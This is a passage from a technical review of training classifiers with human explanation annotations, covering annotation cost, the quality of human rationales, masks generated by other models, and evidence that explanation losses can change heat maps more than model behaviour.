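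Drawing boxes around objects takes longer when an image contains many of them. Experts who labelled electron microscope images for *Weakly Supervised Virus Capsid Detection with Image-Level Annotations in Electron Microscopy Images* (2025) made one decision per image when marking whether a virus was present. To draw boxes, they had to find every virus and judge its size, which took more time and left more room for error.

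### What does a whole project cost?

Annotation time can depend far more on the number of examples than on the method of marking them. At the dermatologist's pace, exact masks would take about 46 minutes for 50 images and 153 hours for 10,000. Polygons would take 8 minutes for 50 images and 28 hours for 10,000. Ross and colleagues needed only 50 annotated examples on simple images, and Rao and colleagues improved heat maps with boxes on only 25 photographs. If a project needs so few, even an expert's time may be a small part of its budget.

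It is harder to save money on user studies, because people's response times apply only to the explanations they saw, whereas developers can reuse masks when they try a different network. Lage and colleagues estimated that one full experiment with crowd workers would cost about $1,000, and a team that tests several versions of an explanation has to pay for each one.

A loss of accuracy can look worse than it is when the original score came partly from a shortcut, as it did for the leaf-disease network of Schramowski and colleagues. Estimating the loss fairly requires test data without the shortcut, which may be expensive to collect.

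### Is a human rationale enough for a model?

Researchers often treat human rationales as the ground truth, the correct answer against which they score a model's explanations. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested the human rationales themselves on six datasets. Their two main measures are versions of the word-deletion tests described earlier:

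sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the rationale))

Here p is the model's probability for the label it chose after reading the full text. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose an annotator highlights one phrase of praise in a film review, and a model gives these invented probabilities:

| What the model reads | Probability of "positive" |
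|---|---|
| The full review | 0.90 |
| The highlighted phrase alone | 0.85 |
| The review without the phrase | 0.70 |
| Nothing | 0.50 |

Sufficiency is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the phrase is nearly enough to support the label. Comprehensiveness is only 0.20, because the rest of the review contains other praise.

The raw scores can mislead because, as the last row shows, even an empty rationale would have a sufficiency of 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale sufficiency so that an empty rationale scores 0, which gives (0.95 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.875 in this example. They divide comprehensiveness by the largest possible drop, which gives 0.20/0.40 = 0.50.

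Human rationales often did badly on these tests, sometimes because the annotator had left something out. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, an annotator left the album's title out of the rationale, which scored 0.005 for sufficiency. In an abusive comment, an annotator missed the second of two personal attacks. That rationale had a perfect sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the model could still detect the abuse from the remaining attack.

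In other cases, the problem was in the model. An annotator marked "sits" and "laying" as the words that made two sentences contradict each other. Most readers would accept that reason, but sufficiency was only 0.002 because the model had not learned that the words conflict.

The scores also depended heavily on the model. On five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for much simpler ones. The scores also kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had settled. The annotations stayed the same, so these scores measure how well a rationale suits a particular model and cannot show by themselves whether the rationale is right.

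Carton and colleagues also checked how often RoBERTa reached the correct label from the rationale alone. A version trained on full texts became less accurate on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI and on SST, a set of short film-review excerpts, but more accurate on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. A model that sees only the human rationale therefore can't be relied on to reach the human label, although on some tasks the rationale helps by removing distractions. The SST result is weaker evidence about human reasons because a program assembled those rationales from people's ratings of phrases.

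Training on rationales alone made RoBERTa better at using them on four of the six datasets, and on three of these it did better than a model that read full texts. These gains may not mean that a model that learned to highlight like a person would also become more accurate, because the length of a highlight can give away the label. In e-SNLI, where the improvement was significant, annotators highlighted nearly 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but only 16% when it neither followed from the other nor contradicted it. A model could learn to use that difference without understanding the words, and it would have no human highlights for new texts.

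### Enough evidence or all of it?

Annotators can mark just enough evidence to justify a label, or everything relevant to it. Those who marked the film reviews that Zaidan collected were not asked to find all the evidence, while e-SNLI annotators had instructions to mark every relevant word. If an explanation loss penalises a model for using any unmarked word, annotations that are merely sufficient will teach it to avoid good evidence that the annotator had no reason to mark.

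Carton and colleagues removed words at random from human rationales. Rationales for film reviews and abusive comments remained sufficient after losing many words, because they repeated the same kind of evidence, such as phrases of praise. Rationales for fact-checking and reading comprehension became insufficient much faster, because losing one detail, such as an album title, can make the rest of a rationale useless. Developers should therefore check for omissions most carefully in tasks where pieces of evidence depend on each other.

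Several annotators can fill in what others miss, but they also disagree. The eight people who judged single words in 2006 had an average agreement of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that even experienced radiologists disagree about both the diagnosis and the region that shows it. Its method worked better with detailed masks than with coarse boxes, but the masks and boxes came from different datasets, so the extra detail may not explain the difference.

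Developers can combine annotations by taking the union, which contains everything that anyone marked, or the intersection, which contains only what everyone marked. Suppose two radiologists draw boxes on an X-ray divided into 100 cells. One box covers 20 cells, the other covers 16, and they share 8, so the union has 28 cells and the intersection has 8. If a heat map has 10 hot cells, all in the larger box and 4 of them in the shared area, then 100% of the hot cells are in the union but only 40% are in the intersection.

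A loss that penalises heat outside the mask should work better with the union, because it then doesn't penalise the model for using evidence that at least one expert considered relevant. Faruqui and Dubey use this combination for chest X-rays. The intersection may be better for a loss that requires the model to fill the mask, because the union might force the model to use areas that one person marked by mistake. This is only a rule of thumb, since the union performed well even when Kamp and colleagues trained attention weights to cover the highlighted words.

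Disagreement also helps to identify poor work. In the web-page task, keeping only judgments whose supporting passages overlapped raised the accuracy of five workers' combined answer from 92% to 96%. In another version, a second worker reviewed the first worker's judgment and passage. The first worker was wrong in 22% of cases, and reviewers corrected about four-fifths of those errors without adding new ones. But annotators with the same training may make the same mistakes, which comparing their marks will not reveal.

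### Reasons that people cannot mark

A highlight can only mark text that is present. The evidence that a comment contains no personal attack is the absence of abuse, so the correct rationale is empty. In the dataset that Carton and colleagues used, annotators highlighted less than 5% of the words in harmless comments and about 35% in abusive ones. RoBERTa predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, which gave the empty rationales high sufficiency. After rescaling, these rationales were hardly more informative than no text.

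Workers who judged web pages had a similar problem. In about 10% of cases, they reported that no text on the page supported their decision, often because the page was mostly images.

On some tasks, people do not know the answer. The volunteers in the first stage of Shu and colleagues' experiment, for example, did hardly better than guessing. If a developer asked such people to highlight their reasons and trained a model to match those highlights, the model would learn from reasons that barely predict the label.

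### Tasks with a known answer and a known reason

Researchers can avoid asking people for rationales by building a task in which the question determines which part of the input is important. Planted shortcuts do this for misleading evidence, since researchers know where they put the misleading patch. *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) does it for valid evidence by adapting datasets in which models answer questions about a text.

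In their version, the model only has to predict whether the text contains the answer. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the text includes "The capital of France is Paris", that whole sentence should matter most, because a model would need outside knowledge to recognise "Paris" alone as the answer. Rychener and colleagues therefore score explanations by whether they pick out the whole sentence. They use only texts that contain an answer and that the model classified correctly, since the reason for a wrong prediction may lie elsewhere.

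This still requires people to have marked the answers in the original datasets, but nobody has to say which words seem convincing. To check the result, the researchers deleted the answer sentence and, separately, everything except that sentence. Deleting the answer sentence lowered the model's probability much more than deleting everything else, so the model depended on that sentence.

The check is necessary because a correct answer does not prove that a model used the intended sentence. The method also assumes that one sentence is enough, which was true of 86.4% of the questions examined in the original dataset. It tests whether an explanation identifies what the model needed, which is weak evidence of whether a reader would understand it.

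### Can another model draw the masks?

Software can produce thousands of masks without an annotator. One option is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in images but doesn't know which of them matter for a task. In an image of dogs, it may outline mostly the surroundings. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, instead train a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. For an image x with the correct label y, the masker learns a mask M that brings this difference close to 1:

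f_y(x ⊙ M) − f_y(x ⊙ (1 − M))

Here f_y is the classifier's probability for the correct label, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its value in the mask. The first term is high when the region the mask selects is enough to predict the label, and the second is low when little evidence for the label remains outside that region. Other terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then trains to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask, and the two networks continue to alternate training.

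The table gives the classifier's accuracy with different masks on four collections of photographs.

| Mask used in training | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| SAM outlines | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
| Brightness of each pixel | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
| Learned mask | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

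Hong and colleagues write that both SAM and brightness masks did better than training without a mask, but SAM masks lowered accuracy on all four of these collections. More surprisingly, brightness masks beat SAM masks every time. Nobody would accept "this pixel is bright" as a reason for calling something a car, so a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that a mask reflects sensible reasons.

The learned masks did better, but their benefit was uneven on photographs from a different collection. The classifier with learned masks beat an ordinary classifier in eight of 12 combinations of training and test collections and lost in the other four. After training on LabelMe, the classifier with learned masks scored 96.6% on Caltech101 and the ordinary classifier scored 90.0%. After training on SUN09, they scored 65.8% and 73.4%, respectively, on the same photographs.

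Learned masks are also somewhat circular, because the masker selects regions that make the classifier confident. If the classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, a mask over the water meets that criterion. A person who drew a box around the bird would add the missing information that the water is irrelevant. Four volunteers compared the learned masks with SAM's and preferred the learned ones somewhat more often, but this shows only that the masks looked better to them.

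Vision-language models, which process both images and text, come closer to replacing the annotator's judgment. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used one to train driving and robot systems that imitate recorded demonstrations. The model viewed 25 frames from each driving demonstration, described the task and listed objects that might appear. Another program found and tracked those objects. The vision-language model then chose the ones that mattered for the next action, such as a pedestrian in the road but not one on the pavement. Training penalized the driving network for responding to areas away from the chosen objects.

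On simulated routes that were not in the training data, the new method raised the average driving score from 12.2 to 30.2. This was about 1.7 points above the best method that used recordings of where human drivers looked, but the new method's score had a standard error of 2.8, so the two may be equally good. Equal performance would still be useful, because recording gaze requires special equipment. The new method also helped a real robot arm when distracting objects were in view. The arm lifted a carrot in seven of ten attempts, up from one, and pulled a pot in six, up from none.

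These masks have drawbacks of their own. The researchers had to train a separate detector for the robot's gripper because the standard one missed it. The vision-language model rated importance only when the set of visible objects changed, so it could miss a pedestrian who was already in view and then stepped into the road. Gong and colleagues found that performance kept improving until about 75% of the frames had masks, so the method also depends on having many masks.

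A mask from a vision-language model is best treated as a guess about what a person would mark. It may be a good one, since these models learn from enormous amounts of internet material, but neither Gong and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tested whether people could predict the trained systems better. Developers can check the guess by asking people to mark a sample of the same images. At the dermatologist's pace, marking 100 images would take between 17 minutes and an hour and a half.

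## Does the training change the model or only its explanation?

An explanation loss acts on a heat map or a set of word scores, but developers use it because they want the model to behave differently. Getting from one to the other takes three premises:

1. The explanation reflects the model's behaviour.
2. Constraining the explanation therefore constrains the behaviour.
3. The annotation names the right features.

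A network whose heat map has moved from a corner marker to the lungs may still rely on the marker unless all three are true.

### Does the explanation reflect the model?

This premise is easiest to check when researchers know how a model reaches its answers. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models of the same design to answer questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as whether there is a red circle to the left of a blue pentagon. One model's training grids included some red circles in the wrong places, so it had to take position into account. In the other model's grids, every red circle was in the right place, so it could look for red circles and ignore the pentagon.

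A method that reflects the model should explain these two differently, but Belsare and colleagues report that widely used methods failed to distinguish them. They tested methods for models that combine images and text. Input gradients on an ordinary image network may do better, but there is reason for doubt because the network that Friedrich and colleagues corrected on Decoy MNIST had clean input-gradient maps but not clean LIME maps.

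### A zero penalty on a model that uses only the shortcut

Even an accurate explanation may not be enough, because an input gradient measures the effect of a very small change in a feature, while a shortcut can cause errors when the feature changes a lot.

In the Decoy MNIST training images, the grey square has a brightness of 255 beside every 0 and 230 beside every 1. Suppose a network only has to tell these two digits apart. It ignores the digit and computes a score from the square's brightness s:

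z(s) = 4 − 1.6 × [max(0, s − 240) − max(0, s − 245)]

The probability of "1" is then 1/(1 + e^−z). An ordinary network needs only two hidden units to compute this score.

| Brightness of the square | Where it occurs in training | Score | Slope of the score | Probability of "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | beside every 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.982 |
| 242.5 | nowhere | 0 | −1.6 | 0.500 |
| 255 | beside every 0 | −4 | 0 | 0.018 |

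The score is flat around both training values and drops steeply between them. The gradient penalty is therefore exactly zero on every training image, and the cross-entropy is only 0.018. But brightening the square beside a 1 from 230 to 255 lowers the probability of "1" from 0.982 to 0.018. Using log probabilities in the penalty doesn't help, because the score itself is flat.

The penalty permits this function, but training may not find it. The networks that Ross and colleagues trained did recover on test images with random squares. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that a gradient penalty works across the whole range of inputs only if the model is very smooth. They analyse functions drawn from a Gaussian process, in which θ is the distance over which a function typically changes. They set the gradient on an irrelevant feature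 to zero at every training point and then change that feature by δ. The output still changes, by at least an amount that grows with

δ × α/β

where α/β is the average value of 1/θ². To keep this small, the functions have to change slowly.

Developers usually can't smooth a neural network's response to irrelevant features without also smoothing its response to useful ones. Heo and colleagues showed this problem in a small network with two features, one of them irrelevant. When they used only a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes didn't depend on the irrelevant feature at any training point, but it curved between those points. It became straight only when they also added a strong penalty on the size of the parameters.

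### What if the marked region contains the shortcut?

A mask marks the part of an image a model should use, but that part can contain both good evidence and a shortcut. The problem was obvious in Stammer and colleagues' coloured digits, where colour and shape shared the same pixels. It can also occur in X-rays, where it is harder to see.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays taken from either the front or the back. In training, 90% of the images with pneumonia came from one direction. The test images reversed this pattern, so a network that relied on the direction would do worse than guessing. Experts marked the signs of pneumonia with boxes.

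They compared several ways of using the boxes. One was the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. Another, GradMask, takes the difference between the two class scores and penalises its gradient outside the box. A third, ActDiff, doesn't use heat maps. It shuffles the pixels outside the box and penalises the distance between the network's internal activity on the shuffled and original images. The table gives averages over ten runs. Overlap is measured on input-gradient maps, and 1 is a perfect match.

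| Training | AUC | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

ActDiff predicted best, although its heat maps overlapped with the boxes slightly less than those from ordinary training. GradMask produced the best heat maps but predicted no better than chance, so a developer who chose by heat maps would have picked the wrong network.

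One likely reason is that the direction of the X-ray changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso all look, so the shortcut extended into the boxes. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods is guaranteed to remove a shortcut inside the marked region. In an artificial test, where the shortcut was a small square away from the shapes that mattered, accuracy and overlap did rise together.

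AUC and overlap also rose together in a test on detecting enlarged hearts, where the model could use the hospital as a shortcut. GradMask raised AUC from 0.70 to 0.74 and overlap from 0.40 to 0.57. But training on images whose pixels were shuffled outside the mask gave a higher AUC (0.77) and a lower overlap (0.38), and the input-gradient penalty reduced AUC to 0.57.

Correcting for a shortcut that isn't there can make a model perform worse. When the direction of the X-ray had no connection with pneumonia, ordinary training scored 0.76 and ActDiff scored 0.60. The researchers caution that they used small medical datasets and extreme changes between training and test, so the relation between heat maps and accuracy may be stronger elsewhere.

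### A gain that survived the wrong annotations

The sharpest dispute about explanation losses concerns visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. Models can often answer correctly without using the picture. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour and usually be right. The VQA-CP dataset tests for this by making different answers common in the training and test sets. For example, the most common answer to questions about which sport a picture shows might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

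HINT, the method that Friedrich and colleagues later tested on pictures of clothing, was designed for this task. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps from an earlier study in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question. These maps covered about 6% of the data. The model divides each photograph into regions, and each region's human importance is

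E_in / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in and E_out are the average values of the map inside and outside the region. The model's own importance score for a region is the gradient of the correct answer's score, summed over the features that describe the region.

HINT compares people's ranking of the regions with the model's. For each pair of regions that the model ranks in the wrong order, HINT adds the difference between the model's scores to the loss. If people ranked the bananas above the market stall, but the model gives the bananas 0.2 and the stall 0.5, that pair adds 0.3. Pairs in the right order add nothing, so HINT needs no target size for the gradients.

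Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP and from 62.9% to 63.4% on the standard dataset. Training the model's attention weights on the same human maps left VQA-CP accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues thought this was because attention is a less faithful explanation than gradients. They hid regions one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. The resulting ranking of regions had a correlation of 0.48 with gradients and 0.10 with attention.

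In a related test on image captions, 42 online workers found HINT's heat maps more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and the original model's in 33.1%. The method seemed to have improved both the model's answers and the reasons behind them.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) then trained the same kind of model on the wrong regions. They tested HINT and a similar method, SCR, which penalises a model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. The table gives accuracy on the VQA-CP test.

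| Regions the model learned to use | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Regions people considered relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Regions people considered irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Almost all of the gain remained without any useful annotation. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss disrupts training enough for the model to forget which answers are common. HINT with the relevant regions lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0% to 73.9%. Forgetting common answers helps on VQA-CP, where they differ between the training and test data, but should hurt where they stay the same. On the standard dataset, accuracy did fall from 64.4% to 61.3% when the researchers trained only on the annotated examples.

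They also tried a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. It used no annotation and reached 48.9% when applied to just 1% of the training data.

The annotations had some effect on the explanations, since models trained on the relevant regions were better than the others at basing correct answers on those regions. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. Accuracy did improve, but that is poor evidence that the model had learned to rely on the relevant regions.

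Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object to the way researchers have tested visual grounding methods. The models receive a computer-generated description of each image region, which often lacks information that is in the picture, and a model can't learn to use an object that is missing from its input. Reich and Schultz report that the methods can be much more effective when the evaluation takes this into account. This is a good defence of visual grounding, but it doesn't restore the original interpretation of HINT's gains.

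The effect of a wrong annotation also differs between tasks. On Decoy MNIST, penalizing input gradients with arbitrary masks produced only a small part of the gain that correct masks did. Developers therefore need to repeat this comparison between arbitrary and correct annotations on their own data, including text, where gains from highlighted words have been inconsistent.

### Four uses of the same annotation

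Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism and looked for a method that would pass the random-region test. They combined the usual prediction error with four objectives. Here x_e is the input with only the important regions, x_u is the input with only the unimportant ones, e is the human annotation and ẽ is the model's explanation:

- Sufficiency minimises −log f_y(x_e), so the model should give the correct answer y from the important regions alone.
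- Uncertainty minimises KL(uniform, f(x_u)), the distance between the model's probabilities and equal probabilities for all answers. Without the important regions, the model should not favour any answer.
- Invariance minimises ‖ẽ_u‖₁, the total importance that the explanation gives to unimportant regions.
- Alignment maximises cos(e, ẽ), the similarity between the human annotation and the explanation.

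The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives change the input and train the model's answer directly, so they don't depend on the explanation being faithful. The invariance and alignment objectives act on the explanation and require all three premises to hold.

The next table gives results on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, after the frequency of each answer changed. Plausibility is the rank correlation between human and model importance scores.

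| Training | Accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 0.09 |
| Invariance | 38.9% | 0.29 |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| All four | 43.8% | 0.23 |

With random annotations, the combined method scored 33.3%, worse than ordinary training, so its accuracy gain with real annotations did depend on their content. But the explanations it produced after training on real annotations were less plausible than the ordinary model's, meaning they agreed less with the annotations.

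Some of the gain needs no annotation, since training on random subsets of regions reached 39.1%. The combined method beat this by 4.7 points, but its lead over random subsets was only 1.9 points on photographs annotated with people's own sharpening maps. The CLEVR-XAI annotations came from the program that made the scenes and contained much less noise.

Ying and colleagues also examined four million individual predictions. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation was highly plausible and about 12.5% of the time when it was highly implausible. Among the least faithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to the model's accuracy. This supports the premise that an explanation's agreement with people means little unless the explanation reflects the model, although the analysis shows only a correlation.

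The study also found no substitute for testing models on changed data. Across its models, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on changed data. Adding measures of sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance did not improve on this, giving a correlation of 0.852.

### Three shortcuts and four measures

These studies used different tasks, shortcuts and losses, which makes it hard to tell when the heat map and the model will change together. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the four VisFIS objectives under controlled conditions. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the type of clothing. Each training set contained one of three shortcuts:

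- a coloured square in the upper-left corner;
- a type of background that tended to go with each type of clothing, for example ships behind shirts;
- a colour tint over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. One set of test images had the same pattern, and another had random shortcuts, which matched 10% of the time because there were ten types of clothing. The researchers trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch and adapted a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tried each of the four objectives at five strengths, with five random starts for each, and also combined all four.

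They measured four things:

1. Robustness is accuracy on the images with random shortcuts.
2. Foreground preference is accuracy on the clothing alone minus accuracy on the shortcut alone. A network that scores 80% on clothing and 60% on shortcuts has a preference of 20 points. A negative value means that the shortcut is more useful to the network than the clothing.
3. Plausibility is the share of the heat map that falls on the clothing.
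4. Fidelity is how well the heat map ranks the pixels that affect the network's answer.

The fidelity score needs a closer look. A program replaces more and more pixels with a neutral value, once starting with those the heat map ranks highest and once with those it ranks lowest. The score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

where n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps in the highest-first order and 0 if it doesn't, and Lᵢ is the same for the lowest-first order. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02, so early steps count most. If the answer changes at the first step in the highest-first order but only at the last step in the lowest-first order, the score is 1.55. Reversing the heat map's ranking would give −1.55.

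Without guidance, the networks learned the shortcuts as intended. As the pattern became stronger, accuracy rose on images that followed it and fell on images with random shortcuts. Guidance helped most when the pattern was strong and made no noteworthy difference to accuracy when there was no shortcut to correct. The table shows the results for ResNet18, with the largest average gains in percentage points.

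| Objective | Robustness | Foreground preference | Plausibility | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | up to +4.8 | clearest increase | modest gains | often lower |
| Uncertainty | rarely better | inconsistent | no consistent gain | no clear pattern |
| Invariance and alignment | at most +1.6 | small, inconsistent gains | up to +14 | higher for some gradient-based maps |

Sufficiency trains the network on images that contain only the clothing. This removes the coloured square and the background, the shortcuts it worked best against. It can't remove a tint, which also covers the clothing, and its gains there were weaker. Combining the methods did not add their gains together, and the combined method often lost more accuracy than the other methods on images that followed the training pattern, where the shortcut still helped.

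Invariance and alignment moved the heat maps onto the clothing, as their formulas require. The change was clearest in input-gradient maps, which the training had used, and in closely related methods. It was weaker when the researchers explained the same networks with LIME, with SHAP (a related method that also fits a simple model to altered inputs), or by hiding patches of the image. If the networks had switched fully to relying on the clothing, all these methods should have shown the change.

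The fidelity results are harder to interpret. With backgrounds that matched the clothing 95% of the time, sufficiency improved robustness and foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. With coloured squares that matched the clothing equally often, the combined method improved robustness, foreground preference and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the heat maps towards the clothing more than it shifted what the network relies on. By contrast, an unguided network that relies on the square can have a very faithful heat map, because the map correctly highlights the square.

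The conclusions for the vision transformer were similar, though it had less room to improve because it started out more accurate. Its fidelity scores rose more often than ResNet18's, but no objective improved them consistently.

These results are the best available evidence that an explanation loss can change the explanation more than the model. However, they come from artificial images with exact, program-generated masks. The researchers used only one kind of explanation during training and did not tune the strengths of the combined method's objectives together. For the main results, they chose each objective's strength by its accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

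The foreground-preference measure also favours sufficiency, because it tests networks on clothing against a plain background, the same kind of image that the sufficiency objective uses in training. The accuracy gains on complete images don't have this problem. Still, the ranking of the objectives may not hold for other tasks. On CLEVR-XAI, alignment alone raised accuracy by 4.8 points, slightly more than sufficiency did.

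### Training on changes to the irrelevant features

If a feature is irrelevant, the model should give the same answer when it changes. Heo and colleagues train for this directly with the loss

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y), where every |εᵢ| ≤ κ

Here ℓ is the prediction error, m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest, and ε is a change of at most κ to each irrelevant feature. The weight α sets how much the worst such change counts. CAIPI's counterexamples also change irrelevant features, but they use a few chosen changes, whereas this loss uses the worst one.

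The method can catch the network that read only the brightness of the square. If κ is 25, the square beside a 1 can go from 230 to 255, which raises the cross-entropy from 0.018 to 4.02. But if κ is 10, the square reaches only 240, the score is still 4, and the cross-entropy stays at 0.018, so the method misses the problem. The allowed changes have to be at least as large as those the model will encounter in use.

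Finding the worst change exactly is usually impossible, so the researchers tried averaging over random changes, searching step by step for a damaging one, and calculating limits on the output over the whole range of permitted changes. The last method suits only small networks. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group in each dataset, such as skin lesions without a patch or one type of leaf.

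| Training | Digits with decoys | Leaf disease | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Search for damaging changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Search and gradient penalty together | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The digit test was harder than the original Decoy MNIST because the decoy filled half the image and could be on either side. Combining two mediocre methods, a gradient penalty and training with calculated limits, gave about 95% accuracy on the worst group, and gradient measurements help explain why. The gradient penalty made the network almost insensitive to the decoy, but it also weakened the response to the digit, so the decoy's gradient was still 26% as large as the digit's. Training with calculated limits reduced that ratio to 5%, but the decoy's gradient was much larger in absolute terms than with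 the gradient penalty.

Perturbations work poorly with large masks because there are too many possible changes to search. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model trained on random changes. Its inputs are D irrelevant features, which all equal the answer, and one relevant feature, which equals the answer plus noise with variance 1/K. The relevant feature's weight is K/(K + D). If K is 10, the weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features and 0.01 with 990. When a mask covers most of an image, the model may therefore still depend almost entirely on the features the mask was supposed to rule out.

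The approach also worked on ordinary photographs, though only in a small test with six classes and masks that people had approved. The gradient penalty reduced accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while the combined method reduced it only to 94.6% and lowered the network's sensitivity to irrelevant regions more. For the digits, the researchers chose their settings using images where the decoy indicated the wrong digit. Developers without such images will find it harder to choose α and κ.

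### What a guarantee covers, and what physics can add

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) shows that when a model satisfies a constraint on a sample, such as a limit on the gradients of irrelevant features, its average violation over inputs from the same source is also limited. Even a model that satisfies the constraint exactly on the sample may still violate it on some new inputs. The theory also allows developers to limit the average violation on the sample instead of each one, which leaves some slack for noisy annotations.

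Such a guarantee is useful, but it doesn't make the gradient penalty work in the grey square example. New images from the same source would also have squares with a brightness of 230 or 255, where the slope is zero. So the average violation would also be zero, but the network would still fail as soon as the brightness changed.

Better annotations address the remaining premise, that people have marked the right features. Dembinsky and colleagues point to work by Talies and colleagues on finding the tip of a crack in images. Talies and colleagues derived the target explanation from the stress field around the crack tip instead of asking people which parts of the image the network should use. The field is physically connected to the crack, so the annotation describes what produces the data rather than what looks reasonable to a viewer. Dembinsky and colleagues think that with annotations like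 these, even losses that act only on the explanation can be useful.

Few tasks have a formula for the right explanation, but people sometimes have simpler causal knowledge. The plant physiologist who ruled out the agar knew that it was part of the laboratory set-up and would not be there in a field. Experts may find it easier to give this kind of reason for excluding a feature than to mark every feature a model should use.

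## Do people understand the resulting explanations better?

Researchers who report that training on human annotations improved a model's explanations usually mean that the explanations better match boxes or highlights that people made. Few have tested whether readers also understand the model better. The most direct test is a small experiment on film reviews in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained two text classifiers, only one of which learned from people's highlights, and asked online workers to compare the classifiers' explanations.

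### Which three sentences are better?

Both models turn each sentence of a review into a list of numbers and compute a weighted sum of these lists. In the supervised model, a sentence's weight is the estimated probability that a person would mark it as a rationale. The unsupervised model is trained without human-marked rationales and learns whatever attention weights help it predict the label.

The reviews came from the collection that Zaidan and colleagues annotated, with 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. An average review had 32 sentences, and annotators had marked about eight of them. The supervised model classified 90.0% of the test reviews correctly and the unsupervised model 88.5%, a difference of three reviews.

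Each model's explanation was the three sentences with the largest weights. Workers saw a review's label and two copies of the review, each with one model's sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or said the two were equal. Strout and colleagues used only the 166 reviews that both models had classified correctly. They ignored workers who failed a check question and required at least two of the others to agree. A second comparison used the same method to compare the unsupervised model's sentences with three random ones.

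| Comparison | First was better | Second was better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised or unsupervised model | 43% | 20% | 36% |
| Unsupervised model or random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |

The preference for the supervised model is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. For one positive review, the supervised model's top sentence called the performances "absolutely breathtaking", while the unsupervised model's top sentence was about New York society. Plot details like that reveal little about the reviewer's opinion.

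But the workers answered almost the same question as the original annotators, who had marked the passages that supported each label. The supervised model had learned to find such passages, so its success shows that it could also find them in new reviews. The workers also knew the label from the start and never had to predict what the model would do. The workers who preferred HINT's heat maps for image captions didn't have to predict the model's behavior either.

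The researchers also noticed that, in the few reviews both models got wrong, the supervised model's sentences tended to support the wrong label, while the unsupervised model's more often supported the right one. Sentences that support the wrong label should be more useful for predicting the model's output, and sentences that support the right label more useful for catching its mistakes. The sample was too small to be conclusive, and the main comparison excluded wrong predictions.

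### How to test whether people can predict a model

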